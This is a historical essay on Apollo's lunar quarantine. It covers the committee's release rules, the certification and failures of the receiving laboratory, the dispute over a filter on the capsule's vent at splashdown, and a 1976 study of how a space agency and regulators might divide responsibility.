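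| A replicating organism but no harm | Did it come from Earth? | If it is a harmless Earth microbe, release. If it is an Earth microbe that can cause disease, release under conditions. If its origin is unknown, further tests, release under conditions, or release after sterilisation |
| Harm to a test species | Did a poison or an organism cause it? | If a poison, release, with conditions if necessary. If a replicating organism, further tests, then release under conditions or only of sterilised samples. If nobody can explain the harm, further tests |

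Pugel describes the third result as a replicating organism that causes harm. The committee's wording also covered a sick animal in which no organism was found. The difference matters because a lunar germ that did not grow in the laboratory's cultures could have been detected only by the illness it caused.

To decide whether a microbe came from Earth, staff would compare it with microbes collected from the astronauts, the spacecraft and its equipment before launch. They could also look for it in a duplicate sample. If a common, harmless microbe did not appear there, the committee would treat its absence as a further sign of contamination from Earth. This is sensible for a recognisable skin bacterium, but an organism that was rare on the Moon might also be missing from the second sample. To identify a poison, staff would expose the affected species to sterilised lunar material. If the material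 did the same damage and no organism appeared, the cause was probably chemical.

The further tests, called Phase II, had no time limit. Staff would expose more species to the samples, bring in visiting specialists, and perhaps send cultures to approved laboratories elsewhere. Even at the start of Phase II, the committee could recommend sending some material to institutions that did not work in biology, mostly on condition that they kept it behind biological barriers.

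The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination said its plan would satisfy the regulatory agencies "without undue hardship on NASA". The plan's section on the validity of the tests covers only false alarms. Release was to be delayed no longer than it took to show that a microbe came from Earth or that a poison had done the harm. The plan has no section on missed organisms and no estimate of how often the tests would miss one, although the committee had considered reliability when it set the 1.2 kilograms. It does include a limit for camera film, whose sterilisation was to fail no more than once in 10,000 times. Nobody could have calculated a similar figure for an unknown lunar germ, but the laboratory could have measured how often its tests missed a few Earth microbes hidden in sterile rock.

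The crew had simpler rules. If they stayed healthy for 21 days after leaving the Moon, including the flight home, they could leave quarantine. If someone fell ill, they could still leave once doctors had traced the illness to an Earth germ or shown that it was not infectious. If doctors could not find the cause, NASA's medical team would recommend what to do and the committee would review the recommendation. Most diseases on Earth, including most that spread fast enough to cause epidemics, show symptoms within 21 days of exposure.

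Testing the samples took 50 to 80 days, depending on the results, so the committee had to release the Apollo 11 crew before the tests were finished. It asked for medical surveillance to continue, as Apollo Explorer recounts. The committee cleared the samples a month later, and Gilruth was free to release them at noon on 12 September. By then the astronauts had been home for 33 days and had a worldwide tour on their schedule. If a mouse had fallen ill in early September, quarantining them again would have done little good. The committee's case for releasing the crew was that three heavily exposed men had stayed well, which did not rule out infection without symptoms or show whether lunar material could harm plants such as wheat. The Space Science Board had made both points in 1965 about crews returning from Mars, while accepting a three-week quarantine for the Moon.

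To handle a landing that went wrong, the committee relied on a Quarantine Control Officer, a post it traced to one of MSC's own management instructions. He was to get direction from the committee's regulatory members before acting, as far as the disaster allowed. He also had to write a plan in advance for several kinds of emergency landing, and the regulatory agencies had to approve it.

### Certifying the laboratory

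The committee also had to decide whether the building would contain an unknown germ. NASA copied the containment at the Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, the strictest used for dangerous Earth germs. Staff would handle samples inside sealed vacuum chambers and cabinets. The building formed a second barrier, with its air pressure kept below the pressure outside so that any leak would draw air in.

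One proposal was to test the barriers with live disease organisms. Gilruth objected, and Charles Berry, who ran MSC's medical work and sat on the committee, questioned it on scientific and ethical grounds. NASA never ran the test. The objection was reasonable, since a leak during the test would have caused the accident the laboratory existed to prevent, and the 1964 conference had already recommended harmless microbes for rehearsals.

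MSC began with its own inspection. In October 1968 Gilruth appointed a team of eleven, with eight members from MSC, two from elsewhere in NASA, and only one, A. G. Wedum of Fort Detrick, from outside the agency.

In mid-February 1969, George Mueller, whose office had just taken over back contamination within NASA, brought staff from the regulatory agencies to Houston. Agriculture and Interior sent separate teams, which each wrote reports, and Interior's team concentrated on the fish and invertebrate tests. According to Apollo Explorer, the visitors found the laboratory far from ready, with faulty equipment, too few technicians, some of them untrained, and deficient biological test procedures. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the lunar spacecraft, adds that they asked for tighter controls on even the smallest operations. Their reports went to John Pickering, a NASA official who was the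 committee's executive secretary.

A long rehearsal that began on 3 March exposed scores of faults, most of them minor. Traces of organic matter got into the vacuum chamber where staff would open the sample boxes, which threatened the science more than the public. The gloves through which technicians handled samples kept developing holes, a direct failure of containment. On 7 April Sencer wrote to NASA's Administrator, Thomas Paine. The committee believed that MSC was not cooperating because its engineers thought the problem unimportant.

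By then headquarters had set the laboratory a tight deadline. A March 1969 directive required MSC to submit its full quarantine plan 90 days before a lunar mission. For a launch on 16 July, the plan was due on 17 April, when a review team was just starting another inspection of the laboratory.

Gilruth put his assistant, Richard Johnston, in charge of the laboratory's operations, while the director, Persa Raymond Bell, kept his title. Johnston demanded written procedures for everything and organised the work around convincing the committee. In May Gilruth set up a panel, chaired by Johnston, to review changes in equipment and procedures.

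The committee certified the laboratory as a biological containment facility on 5 June 1969, 41 days before launch and before staff had run the last full rehearsal. By then MSC had dealt with most, but not all, of the open questions. Carter reports that the June rehearsal disappointed the technical staff, while Apollo Explorer mentions only minor technical problems and Mangus and Larsen call it successful overall.

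The February inspections show that the outsiders could get changes made. They had access and found real faults, and within weeks MSC had a new manager and stricter reviews. Mangus and Larsen think NASA could not have gone ahead with the landing without certification. According to Apollo Explorer, however, the committee gave way on containment at least as much as the engineers did, which fits its weakening position as the launch approached.

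### How quarantine ended

In mid-January 1970, after two landings, the committee advised NASA's Administrator to stop quarantining crews. According to Robinson, it gave three reasons: the chemistry of the rocks was incompatible with conventional life; tests on Apollo 11 and 12 material had shown no sign of danger to plants or animals; and the samples represented the Moon's various kinds of terrain, on and below the surface, in the dark plains called maria and in the highlands. The committee wanted the laboratory to continue biological tests on samples and to keep its barriers, partly because the barriers kept the rocks clean.

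The third reason was the weakest, because both crews had landed on maria and nobody had yet visited the highlands. It had some basis, since meteorite impacts throw highland fragments across the plains. The Space Science Board raised the difference between maria and highlands when it met in February. Apollo 13 was to land at a highland site two months later, and the Board saw no reason to drop quarantine for that flight. It agreed that later crews would not need quarantine unless a new site was different enough to require it.

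Robinson objected for a different reason. At a NASA subcommittee meeting a week after the committee's decision, scientists heard that no Earth microbes had been found at the landing sites, where they had expected large numbers. The preliminary conclusion was that lunar material killed microbes or stopped them from growing. Robinson thought this, together with the unexplained plant growth, should count as an adverse effect until somebody understood it. Under the committee's rules he was wrong, because a poison does not spread and so was no reason to hold the samples. He had a stronger case for wanting the unknowns explained before the rules changed.

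Accounts differ on who proposed the change. Johnston and colleagues write that the committee agreed with NASA's recommendation. Apollo Explorer, citing the minutes of the January meeting, reports that the committee reached the recommendation itself after a long discussion, and Robinson also treats the advice as the committee's own. The minutes are better evidence than the account by Johnston, a NASA manager writing five years later. But NASA held six of the committee's seats, so the two versions may not differ much.

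An explosion forced Apollo 13 to turn back without landing. NASA kept quarantine for Apollo 14, whose crew were to take a deep core that might differ from surface samples. Alan Shepard, Edgar Mitchell and Stuart Roosa were the last crew to go through it, in early 1971. NASA used two mobile quarantine trailers and an extra helicopter transfer to get them back to Houston five days sooner than earlier crews.

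On 26 April 1971 George Low, by then NASA's acting Administrator, signed the decision to end lunar quarantine. Four years earlier he had gone to Atlanta to arrange a quicker release. By Pugel's count, a quarter of the lunar material that Apollo returned had come back under quarantine.

The committee continued through Apollo 17, but biological testing decreased. Apollo 15 had a third as many biological tests as earlier missions, and the only animal tests for Apollo 16 and 17 used cultured cells. Some longer studies began only after the rules had relaxed. Staff injected germ-free mice with lunar material and followed them for up to 20 months. The dust stayed in their bodies for life and caused mild inflammation but no sign of infection.

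Johnston and colleagues' book states that the quarantine programme "established definitely that no life exists on the moon". In a chapter of the same book, Taylor and colleagues more cautiously call the findings consistent with a sterile lunar surface. They examined 48 samples from six landing sites, down to a depth of about three metres. Their results are a good reason to stop quarantining astronauts but cannot show that the whole Moon is lifeless.

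## The dispute over opening the capsule at sea, and what Apollo 11 showed

The tests in Houston could detect only organisms that arrived there. The command module, the capsule that carried the crew home, would first land in the Pacific, where a fan would draw in outside air to cool the astronauts and push cabin air out through a vent. A swimmer would then open the hatch. A lunar organism floating in the cabin could escape through the vent or the hatch days before technicians tested Moon dust by feeding it to cockroaches.

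The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination made two proposals to close this gap, and NASA rejected both. The dispute tested the committee harder than anything in the laboratory did, because stricter quarantine in the laboratory added expense and delay, but at sea it could also kill an astronaut.

### A crane or a filter

The committee raised the problem on 13 April 1966, in its first months. According to Meltzer, it wanted the recovery ship to lift the capsule aboard unopened, with the crew and the rocks inside, and put it in a large airtight van. The van would travel to Houston and dock with an airlock in the laboratory wall. The alternative was a filter on the vent, fine enough to stop bacteria.

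NASA's engineers had practical objections to the crane. They calculated that the crew could not survive in the poorly ventilated cabin in equatorial waters without extra cooling. In eight-foot swells, the load on the crane could reach 44,000 pounds, over its limit of 32,000, and the Navy did not rate these cranes for lifting people. A capsule that left the water at the wrong moment would swing and could hit the ship, as had happened in another recovery. John Stonesifer, who ran the recovery systems branch in Houston, had seen aircraft carriers drift onto spacecraft and destroyers run into them.

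A filter that removed 99.9 percent of bacteria would have cut air circulation in the cabin by about 83 percent. NASA studied two remedies and rejected both as impractical. Water-cooled garments would have added about 80 pounds, barely kept the crew cool enough, and left the cabin at 98 percent humidity. A stronger fan would have worked, but it would have needed 325 watts instead of the existing fan's 15 and added about 470 pounds. These figures suggest that a filter would have been possible in 1966 if NASA had accepted the extra weight.

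On 28 October 1966 the committee accepted NASA's answer, on condition that the cabin air kept circulating on the way home through canisters of lithium hydroxide, which absorbed carbon dioxide but also trapped dust. The committee had been told that the canisters caught 43 to 50 percent of particles on each pass and that the air made 180 passes a day. At the lower figure, 57 percent of the particles would remain after one pass and 0.57¹⁸⁰, or about one part in 10⁴⁴, after a day, which is effectively none.

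But that calculation covers only dust that floats. A grain stuck to a sleeve never reaches the canister, and it can come loose when someone brushes against the sleeve. NASA expected dust to float in weightlessness because it had done so on 19 earlier human flights, none of which had carried dust from the Moon.

The committee confirmed its decision in January 1967 and again that October.

### The committee changes its mind

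In February 1968, after scientists outside government expressed concern, the committee reopened the question. It asked Houston for a full account of containment from the lunar surface to the laboratory and again asked for a filter. According to Apollo Explorer, Apollo officials were surprised because they thought the matter was long settled. The committee had already agreed with them three times. By reversing its decision, the committee lost credibility and more than a year in which engineers could have redesigned the fan.

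The committee pressed harder in October, saying that work on a filter with an extra fan should be "energetically pursued". Gilruth ordered another review, and his staff again concluded that isolation garments, which covered an astronaut from head to toe and filtered his breath, were the best containment available. They also offered stricter measures against dust. A smaller group from the committee tentatively accepted this approach in March 1969, but the full committee did not. On 28 and 29 March it reviewed a rehearsal of the recovery, run with the Apollo 9 flight, and decided that the procedure left a breach that NASA had to correct.

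Vishniac, the Academy's member, proposed an ingenious way around the weight problem. After splashdown, swimmers would attach a filter over the vents from outside, along with a battery pack and a fan strong enough to pull the cabin air through it, so the capsule would carry nothing extra. Houston rejected the plan because it would endanger the swimmers in a rough sea. This was not a strong objection by itself, since swimmers were already going to fasten a flotation collar around the capsule.

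Heat was a stronger objection to filtering the cabin exhaust. Carter reports that Deke Slayton, the former Mercury astronaut who ran flight crew operations, said filtering would make the cabin intolerable within ten to twelve minutes. On Apollo 11, the swimmers took up to half an hour to reach the capsule and pass in the garments. If Slayton was right, the crew would have had to open the vents before anyone could cover them.

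Vishniac thought a large breach anywhere in the recovery made the rest of the quarantine pointless. He complained to Frederick Seitz, the Academy's president, that "the Apollo Program is moving at a pace which we can not stop", and that NASA was using this momentum to brush aside restraints the committee considered essential.

### Sencer's letter of 7 April 1969

Sencer, the committee's chairman, sent Paine two letters on 7 April, 100 days before the launch. In one, he refused to certify the Houston laboratory without drastic changes. In the other, about the recovery, he was much more accommodating.

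He wrote that venting the capsule and letting the crew climb out at sea "violates the concept of containment". If lunar organisms could escape at that point, the rest of an expensive chain of precautions was useless, and NASA would be open to severe criticism from scientists and the public. But he also told Paine that the committee had considered recommending a delay and decided against it. It wanted NASA to require a filter on all later lunar missions, and on the first one only if that would not delay the launch. Until then the "theoretical risk" was acceptable, provided the crew followed strict housekeeping rules to keep lunar dust out of the capsule.

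Once Paine knew that the committee would not ask for a delay, he had little reason to fear what it would do if NASA fitted no filter. Carter thinks Sencer did not want to be remembered as the man who kept America from reaching the Moon by the end of the decade. Carter may be right, but the letters could also differ because the laboratory's faults could be repaired before July without endangering anyone, while the capsule's ventilation was part of a spacecraft that was almost ready to fly.

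NASA still reacted quickly to the letter, though the chairman who wrote it had no veto. Its managers discussed the letter on 9 April. The next day Sam Phillips, the Apollo programme director, told George Low, who now managed the spacecraft project in Houston, to start work on the committee's concerns. By 14 April Low had assigned his staff to look again at the filter, to study whether air could flow from the command module into the lunar module while the crew moved between them, and to see whether a stronger hoisting ring would let a ship's crane lift the capsule with the crew inside, an option that had been rejected earlier. Houston sent its first results to headquarters about ten days later.

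### The May compromise

The committee met on 2 May at Brooks Air Force Base in Texas, one of the regulators' backup sites in case the Houston laboratory was not ready. Johnston, who was now responsible for recovery precautions as well as the laboratory, presented Houston's case.

The astronauts would brush and vacuum the dust off their suits, seal the suits in bags, and leave behind equipment they did not need. While the two spacecraft were joined, the crew would keep the pressure higher in the command module, so that air flowed into the dusty lunar module and out through its relief valve. The canisters would clean the air during the 63-hour trip home. The only likely source of contamination would then be the astronauts, and the garments would contain it. Johnston argued that this made a filter unnecessary, although Houston would keep studying one for later flights. He refused to have the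 crew lifted aboard in the capsule.

The committee found this broadly acceptable for the first mission and gave its final approval by telephone on 19 May.

| Question | What the committee wanted | What Houston wanted | Apollo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vent | A bacterial filter, at least from the second landing | No filter | No filter |
| Leaving the capsule | Ship lifts it aboard with the crew inside | Crew leaves at sea by raft and helicopter | Crew left at sea, and the ship then lifted the empty capsule |
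| Dust | Strict rules for crew and recovery teams | Agreed, and offered extra measures | Vacuuming, controlled airflow and bagged suits |
| Garments | More than garments alone | Garments as the main barrier | Crew dressed inside the capsule with the hatch closed |

Houston changed the last item in the committee's favour. Under an April version of the plan, the astronauts would have climbed into the raft and put on their isolation garments there, breathing unfiltered air over the ocean. In the final version, a swimmer opened the hatch, threw the garments in and shut it again. The hatch opened twice, but the crew put on the garments before coming out.

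The committee also gave way on a question the astronauts knew best, whether to take off their suits inside the lunar module. The Apollo 10 crew had tried out the module in May and advised against removing the suits because an elbow could hit a window in such a cramped space.

The agreement worried people outside NASA. On 16 May, Time wrote that NASA had "lowered its guard". Louis Locke, a pathologist with the Fish and Wildlife Service, warned that an astronaut who fell into the water on his way to the raft would expose the sea life that the quarantine was supposed to protect. In June the committee went on record against abandoning the idea of lifting the capsule aboard with the crew inside.

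After Apollo 11 the committee was still pressing for the filter. Apollo Explorer describes the Manned Spacecraft Center as "unyielding", though the center's engineers kept looking at solutions. There is no sign that NASA ever fitted a filter. For Apollo 12 the two sides dropped the isolation garments as well, provided no one in the crew was ill, and the astronauts came out in clean flight suits and masks.

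### What happened on the way home

Apollo 11 splashed down on 24 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin had found less loose dust in the lunar module than NASA expected, but it clung to every surface it touched, including their suits. Their vacuum cleaner, a brush on the end of an exhaust hose, did not work very well. The canister calculations had assumed the dust would behave differently.

The garments also performed poorly. Johnston had told the committee that their filters stopped 99.98 percent of particles 0.3 microns across. But there was saltwater inside the garments when the crew took them off, so they had probably leaked, which would make the quality of the filters matter less. The crew also became so hot in them that Armstrong and Michael Collins said they were near their limit by the time the helicopter landed.

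Swimmers wiped the vents and hatch with an iodine solution, which could not affect organisms that had already escaped into the air or sea. The committee was satisfied that no breach had occurred during the recovery, and it was right by the standard of the approved plan, which had allowed for the venting.

The historian Dagomar Degroot, who went through the laboratory's records, was much more critical. In the paper quoted in IFLScience's *After Returning From the Moon, the Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined*, Degroot writes that the most plausible lunar microbes would "in all probability" have infected the crew, escaped into the Pacific and broken out of the laboratory. The capsule had also vented on its way down, before any swimmer could have covered the vents.

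### What happened in the laboratory

The warnings went back to late 1968. Degroot and Carter both report that Gilruth's inspection team, led by John Hodge, found 140 deficiencies that December. Meltzer lists 72 mandatory changes and 91 desirable ones, so the team or its readers must have counted differently. Hodge called the laboratory's management "generally sloppy".

The rehearsals of early 1969 confirmed this. In February the gloves on the vacuum boxes failed repeatedly and, by Degroot's account, a filter let mock contaminants out into the car park. In March every laboratory had at least one break in containment. Under real conditions, the failures would have sent almost everyone in the building into quarantine. Degroot adds that every mouse died. The June certificate relied on NASA's assurance that it had fixed the faults, and no outside inspector went back to check.

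Then the real samples arrived:

- On 25 July a photographic technician picked up a film magazine that Aldrin had dropped on the Moon and found black dust all over his hand. He was already in quarantine and took a five-minute shower.
- On 28 July the sewage system malfunctioned and seemed about to break containment, but staff corrected it in time. Over the next two days, Degroot reports, gas bubbled out of a bathroom fixture, and pressure in the drains made urinals and drinking fountains froth.
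- On 31 July a glove on the main vacuum chamber burst between the thumb and forefinger. Air rushed in over most of the samples there, and two technicians went into quarantine.
- On 5 August a leak in an autoclave, a steriliser that works by pressurised steam, exposed four more people. Autoclaves had given trouble since the previous September.

Degroot sees these failures as proof that the laboratory would not have held a lunar germ. They certainly prove that the first barrier failed often. The second barrier worked better for people, because everyone known to have touched lunar material stayed in quarantine or joined it. The drains are more worrying, because staff could quarantine a technician with dust on his hands, but nobody could have known whether something had gone down a pipe. Since there was no lunar germ to escape, the records cannot show how much would have got out, so Degroot's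 "in all probability" is an informed judgement.

### What the public heard

The clearest gap between what NASA knew and what it told the public came in late 1968, when two senior Houston officials assured reporters at a press conference that the agency was taking every precaution. Around the same time, Hodge's team was compiling its list of faults.

Degroot also argues that NASA hid most of the people in quarantine from the public, and that it waited ten hours before telling the press about the photographic technician. The first charge looks overstated. In August 1969, while the people were still in quarantine, Time's *Terrestrial Troubles* reported ten contamination alarms, most of them false, six exposed staff and 23 people in the crew's quarters. That total is right, since Meltzer lists three astronauts, the doctor and engineer who travelled with them, and twelve support staff, and the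 six exposed technicians bring the count to 23. The article did not mention that the drains had frothed, or that every laboratory had failed in March.

### The hospital rule

The rules themselves allowed NASA to break quarantine and rush someone to a hospital in a medical emergency that the staff could not handle. According to Degroot, Carl Sagan was among the scientists who noticed this weakness. An astronaut dying of an unknown lunar infection would have been the most likely to need a hospital, and quarantine existed to contain such infections.

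The rule was less reckless than it sounds, because the quarters had equipment for surgery and dentistry. NASA had also identified doctors who could go in to treat a patient and would then have to stay until quarantine ended. Most emergencies that could not be treated there would have been ordinary ones, such as a heart attack. A better rule would have let a patient with a known, non-infectious condition leave, but not one with an unexplained fever. The committee's release rules already made this distinction for people who were only mildly ill.

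### Was the committee too weak?

Several facts support blaming weak independence. The committee could not forbid anything, and its charter required it to protect the public without compromising the "operational aspects" of Apollo. Two weeks before launch, the regulatory agencies chose a NASA employee, Charles Berry, as their agent, with the power to quarantine the crew, spacecraft or samples at any stage of the flight. Berry had sided with the biologists in arguing for using up to a tenth of the lunar material in quarantine tests, but he would have had to use this power against his own employer.

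It is harder to show that more power would have changed the result. The committee considered asking for a delay but chose not to, so NASA never had to refuse. When Sencer withheld approval over the laboratory, NASA gave him most of what he wanted. A chairman with a formal veto would still have faced the same launch date and public pressure.

Vishniac was a university scientist and the committee's most persistent critic of the recovery plan. Yet in July 1969 The New York Times (1969) reported that he had defended the procedures as adequate and said that no amount of delay could make them foolproof. He was answering Martin Alexander, a Cornell microbiologist who wanted to postpone the landing until a robot had brought back samples. Vishniac may have thought that a public quarrel would achieve nothing by then. He had also told Time that Apollo 11 did not worry him much, because its crew would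 bring back only surface material, but that the precautions should be stricter once astronauts began to dig.

The committee's weak powers probably mattered most in 1966, when it could have insisted on a heavier fan before the design was fixed. It took NASA's word that a filter was impractical.

### Was containment impossible in 1969?

In Degroot's view, the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". If no system of the time could have contained a lunar microbe, a stronger regulator could have done little except forbid the landing.

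This is close to the truth for the astronauts, who had breathed air with lunar dust in it and could not be sterilised. The only options were to wait and watch, or to follow Alexander's suggestion and send a robot first.

By contrast, the laboratory's worst glove failure came from a choice unrelated to public health. Staff kept the rocks in a vacuum to preserve them as they had been on the Moon, so the gloves had to withstand about 15 pounds of pressure per square inch. After the glove burst, the staff switched most of the work to dry nitrogen, which removed much of the strain. They could have used nitrogen from the start, as some had suggested after the March rehearsal. Fixing the leaking autoclaves and bubbling drains would not have required advanced technology either. Mueller admitted to Congress in 1966 that NASA should have seen the need for the laboratory in 1961, not 1964. Three more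 years would have helped with most of the faults on Hodge's list.

### Did anyone really believe in the danger?

Low expectations of back contamination explain more of what happened than weak regulatory powers or poor technology do. Stonesifer thought NASA protected the crew first because it did not expect back contamination, with or without precautions. Christopher Kraft, who directed flight operations, later called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory". The committee held a similar view of the odds, and Sencer himself called the risk theoretical.

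Elliott Levinthal, who ran an instrument laboratory at Stanford's medical school and sat on a NASA biology subcommittee, made the point to Paine five weeks before the launch. Levinthal (1969) wrote that rules against back contamination work only when there is "significant, widespread, and well-founded belief in the risks involved". He still supported the effort as a trial run for Mars, where the danger would be greater. The subcommittee complained that NASA had passed up small extra efforts that would have made the system much more reliable.

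That is a good description of what went wrong with the recovery. People who expected nothing to happen saw no reason to do awkward work for a small improvement. But people's jobs also mattered. The committee's members thought lunar life unlikely too, yet they kept asking for the filter for more than three years because it was their job to worry about it, while Houston's engineers were responsible for getting three men home.

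### The crew came first

NASA can reasonably argue that it put the astronauts' lives first openly and that the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination knew it. Slayton and Johnston said so at the meetings. The committee's own *Quarantine Schemes* allowed for the same priority after a landing that went wrong, stating that quarantine would have to adapt to the "exigencies of the situation". Carter and Meltzer both point out that NASA could have stretched the emergency exception in the 1967 agreement to cover almost anything. In the capsule dispute, NASA instead argued its case for three years and got the committee's consent.

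The engineers also knew much more about the dangers of recovery at sea than about lunar germs, which no one had ever seen. They had seen a ship hit a capsule, and Gus Grissom had nearly drowned in 1961 when his Mercury capsule sank.

Still, the known danger of lifting the capsule with the astronauts inside was not necessarily greater than the uncertain danger of contamination. At Mueller's lower estimate of one in a billion, the expected toll of a germ that killed everyone was 3.4 deaths. If keeping the capsule sealed would have removed a tenth of that risk (an illustrative figure, since nobody knew the real share), it would have saved about a third of a life on average. A lift with an 11 percent chance of killing all three astronauts would have had the same expected toll. With a milder germ or a smaller benefit from the seal, even a much safer lift would not have been worth the risk. The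 comparison depends on values that nobody knew, and the people who chose the estimates worked for NASA.

Opening the capsule at sea was also more avoidable than it seemed in 1969. By then, keeping the capsule closed would have dangerously overheated the crew, and lifting it by crane might have dropped them. In 1966, NASA could have added a filter, with a fan and power supply weighing 470 pounds, and avoided having to weigh the astronauts' safety against the risk of contaminating the ocean.

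## Five ways to divide responsibility between a space agency and its regulators

In 1976 scientists were thinking about bringing samples back from Mars, where life seemed much more likely than on the Moon. NASA had let the Apollo committee lapse, and no law made any federal agency responsible for keeping Martian organisms out. Michaelsen and Mahoney began their study that year, starting from the widely held view that Apollo's precautions would have failed if there had been life on the Moon. They wanted to know why, and how NASA and the regulatory agencies could divide the work better next time.

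### From equipment to people to organisation

The project began as an equipment study titled "Safety of Containment Systems". After looking at the Lunar Receiving Laboratory's experience and the containment technology then available, the researchers decided that the main danger was how people used the equipment. They renamed the project after the "personnel management techniques" that a Martian receiving laboratory would need. Further work convinced them that mistakes came more from how organisations worked than from individuals, so the final report is about organisation.

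The laboratory's record partly supports the researchers. The burst glove of July 1969 was an equipment failure, but it followed from the decision to handle the rocks in a vacuum. Better gloves or training would have helped without changing who made that decision. Still, the researchers played down the technology too much, because no reorganisation could have sterilised astronauts who had already breathed in lunar dust.

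They were also puzzled that NASA had done this badly, because it was famous for managing complicated programmes with detailed network schedules, project teams and shared lines of command. They concluded that NASA had never made preventing back contamination one of its main aims.

The history of NASA's biology office supports this. In January 1960 an advisory committee recommended an Office of Life Sciences whose director would rank equally with the heads of NASA's other programmes, partly because of the possible danger from extraterrestrial life. NASA set up the office that March. An internal review the next year found it too weak and the Office of Space Flight too strong, and in November 1961 NASA abolished the Office of Life Sciences.

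### When a committee of experts works

Michaelsen and Mahoney used a model from the organisation theorist James Thompson to explain what went wrong between the agencies. The model sorts decisions by whether the people involved want the same thing and whether they know what each option would lead to.

| | They share a goal | Their goals differ |
|---|---|---|
| They know what each option would do | Follow an established policy or programme | Negotiate a compromise |
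| They do not know | Pool expert judgement, for instance in a committee | Bargain politically, often under cover of a technical dispute |

The Apollo committee consisted of experts who pooled their judgement, although their agencies had different goals. According to the model, such a committee will keep discussing methods when its members actually disagree about goals. The two researchers argued that people in organisations prefer this because openly admitting that colleagues want different things threatens the organisation's unity.

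In one widely cited incident, NASA allegedly lacked the technology for one of the committee's quarantine procedures, then overcame the problem once the restrictions had ended. The account lacks details, so it is weak evidence. The dispute over the capsule's vent is a better example. NASA's engineers argued in terms of heat, watts and pounds, and the committee's health and agriculture experts could not easily answer them. But the engineers' figures could not determine how much extra weight or danger to the crew was worth accepting to protect the ocean.

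Even members who agreed on every fact could have disagreed about whether the precautions worked. The chance of contamination is the chance that organisms exist multiplied by the chance that they escape if they exist. If the first chance is one in a million and the containment is certain to leak, the overall risk is still only one in a million. A NASA manager could reasonably call that programme a success, while a public health official whose job was to make containment work would call it a failure because any organisms would have escaped. More expertise would not resolve the disagreement, which is about which probability to judge by.

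The model is less convincing when it sorts people by employer, since Berry of NASA wanted to use more lunar material for tests than Vishniac of the Academy did. The committee's members probably all wanted to keep germs out and get the crew home, but weighted the two aims differently. The model can't represent that difference because it treats goals as either shared or not.

### What any arrangement would need

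Michaelsen and Mahoney listed three conditions for success, none of which Apollo fully met.

- Commitment. The people in charge must accept that the risk exists and want to prevent it. In Apollo most of them thought the danger minimal, and for each regulatory agency it was a small part of its work.
- Knowledge. Someone must understand both the hazard and the ways to reduce it. The regulatory agencies knew about diseases and pests from Earth. NASA was in the best position to learn about space, but had given biology a low priority.
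- Resources and legal power. The money was at NASA, while such legal power as existed lay with the regulatory agencies.

As a result, the agencies with the best legal claim to order a precaution could not pay for it. However, an internal memorandum to NASA's General Counsel in September 1969 argued that NASA shared the executive branch's power to control access to the country, and so could quarantine people and materials exposed to other worlds. Robinson (2010), in *Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty*, quotes the memorandum but holds that NASA had no such power.

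The two Minnesota researchers wrote that, in practice, much of the cooperation depended on the informal influence of individuals such as Briggs Phillips, the PHS officer in Houston. They wanted an arrangement that did not depend on having the right person in the right office. They considered five arrangements, all of which needed some new legislation.

### Separate duties for each agency

The first design divides responsibility by statute. The PHS might oversee returning astronauts, the Department of Agriculture samples, and the Department of the Interior wildlife. Each would set its own requirements, and NASA would have to meet them all. The agencies would not need to share a goal because they would make no joint decisions. Congress would have to extend their powers to unknown organisms and to the open ocean, and fund them to study the hazard and to write and enforce rules.

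This design gives the regulators most of what they lacked during Apollo, including their own legal power, money and staff. Its main weakness is that the duties overlap, because the same capsule brings home the crew, the rocks and any dust on the astronauts' clothes, and a rule for one affects the others.

Timing is also a problem because NASA needs to know the requirements when it starts planning a mission, while a regulator with no launch date has reason to keep studying until it is more certain. The agencies might also repeat each other's research and compete for the same specialists. If scientists learned something new about Mars, Congress might have to rewrite the division of duties.

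The researchers expected NASA to respond by setting up another joint committee to reconcile the demands on it. This time, the regulators could force NASA to carry out studies, share information and respect limits, so the compromises would be closer to what the regulators wanted. That sounds more like a strength than a defect. The timing problem is more serious, but Congress could reduce it by setting a date after which a regulator could add requirements only in response to new evidence.

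### Two supervisors, or one team

The second design, matrix organisation, makes a unit answer to two managers for different parts of its work. NASA already used it between its headquarters programme offices and its field centres. Here, the PHS would set the standard for returning astronauts and check that each mission met it, while NASA would design and run the precautions. The receiving laboratory would take orders from both agencies, so a PHS official, unlike Phillips, could instruct its staff.

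That works only if someone above both managers settles their disputes. Inside NASA, the Administrator does this. Between departments, the president would have to do it, but often could not impose an answer because Congress sets the agencies' duties and budgets. The arrangement would also be an expensive permanent structure for a problem that arises on only a few missions.

The third design is a project team. Specialists from each agency would temporarily leave their usual jobs to do one task, such as designing a receiving laboratory. The team's leader would direct the work, and each member's home agency would remain responsible for professional standards. Regulators would help write the plans and would see them early, when they are easier to change.

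The Apollo committee somewhat resembled such a team, but it had no precise objective and answered to no superior. The researchers thought a real team would, in theory, be "uniquely suited" to the problem.

They also required that team members who object to a decision be able to appeal to their home agency, and that the agency be able to appeal to someone above the team's leader. As with the matrix, this is difficult because the departments have no common superior with enough authority. A team also breaks up when its task is finished, so the regulators might have strong influence over the design of a laboratory but none over the opening of the sample boxes.

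### A council under the president

The study found its remaining two designs the most practical. One is a coordinating body in the Executive Office of the President, modelled partly on the National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947. That council has duties set by law and funding from Congress, and it lets departments argue their disputes in front of the president. It may also encourage them to settle those disputes beforehand.

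The government once had a similar body for space policy, the National Aeronautics and Space Council, but abolished it in 1973. Michaelsen and Mahoney suggested reviving it to advise the president on the country's duties under the Outer Space Treaty. Congress would divide the legal powers among the agencies, as in the first design. The council would include a new committee on back contamination, with members from NASA, the PHS, Agriculture, Interior and the Academy.

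The committee would have the same membership as Apollo's, but unlike that committee, it would be funded through the council. A committee that depends on its members' contributions tends to follow whichever member contributes most. Member agencies could also appeal to the president, whereas Apollo's dissenters could only write a separate report.

The researchers thought this would be more cumbersome and harder to set up than running everything through one agency. Also, an appeal to the president helps only if the president has an open mind, and in 1969 a regulator would have been asking the White House to delay the landing it most wanted. An appeal would be more useful for a robotic mission without a famous deadline.

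### Everything inside NASA

The other practical design, which they preferred, was centralisation. Congress would make NASA responsible for preventing back contamination. NASA would again have a life sciences office equal in rank to its other programme offices, and that office would do the research, develop the precautions and apply them through the field centres.

The outside agencies and the Academy would sit on an advisory council with no formal authority, which NASA might abolish once it had enough experts of its own. NASA could also hire the PHS or the Department of Agriculture as contractors, so the health and agriculture officials who had negotiated with NASA would then work for it.

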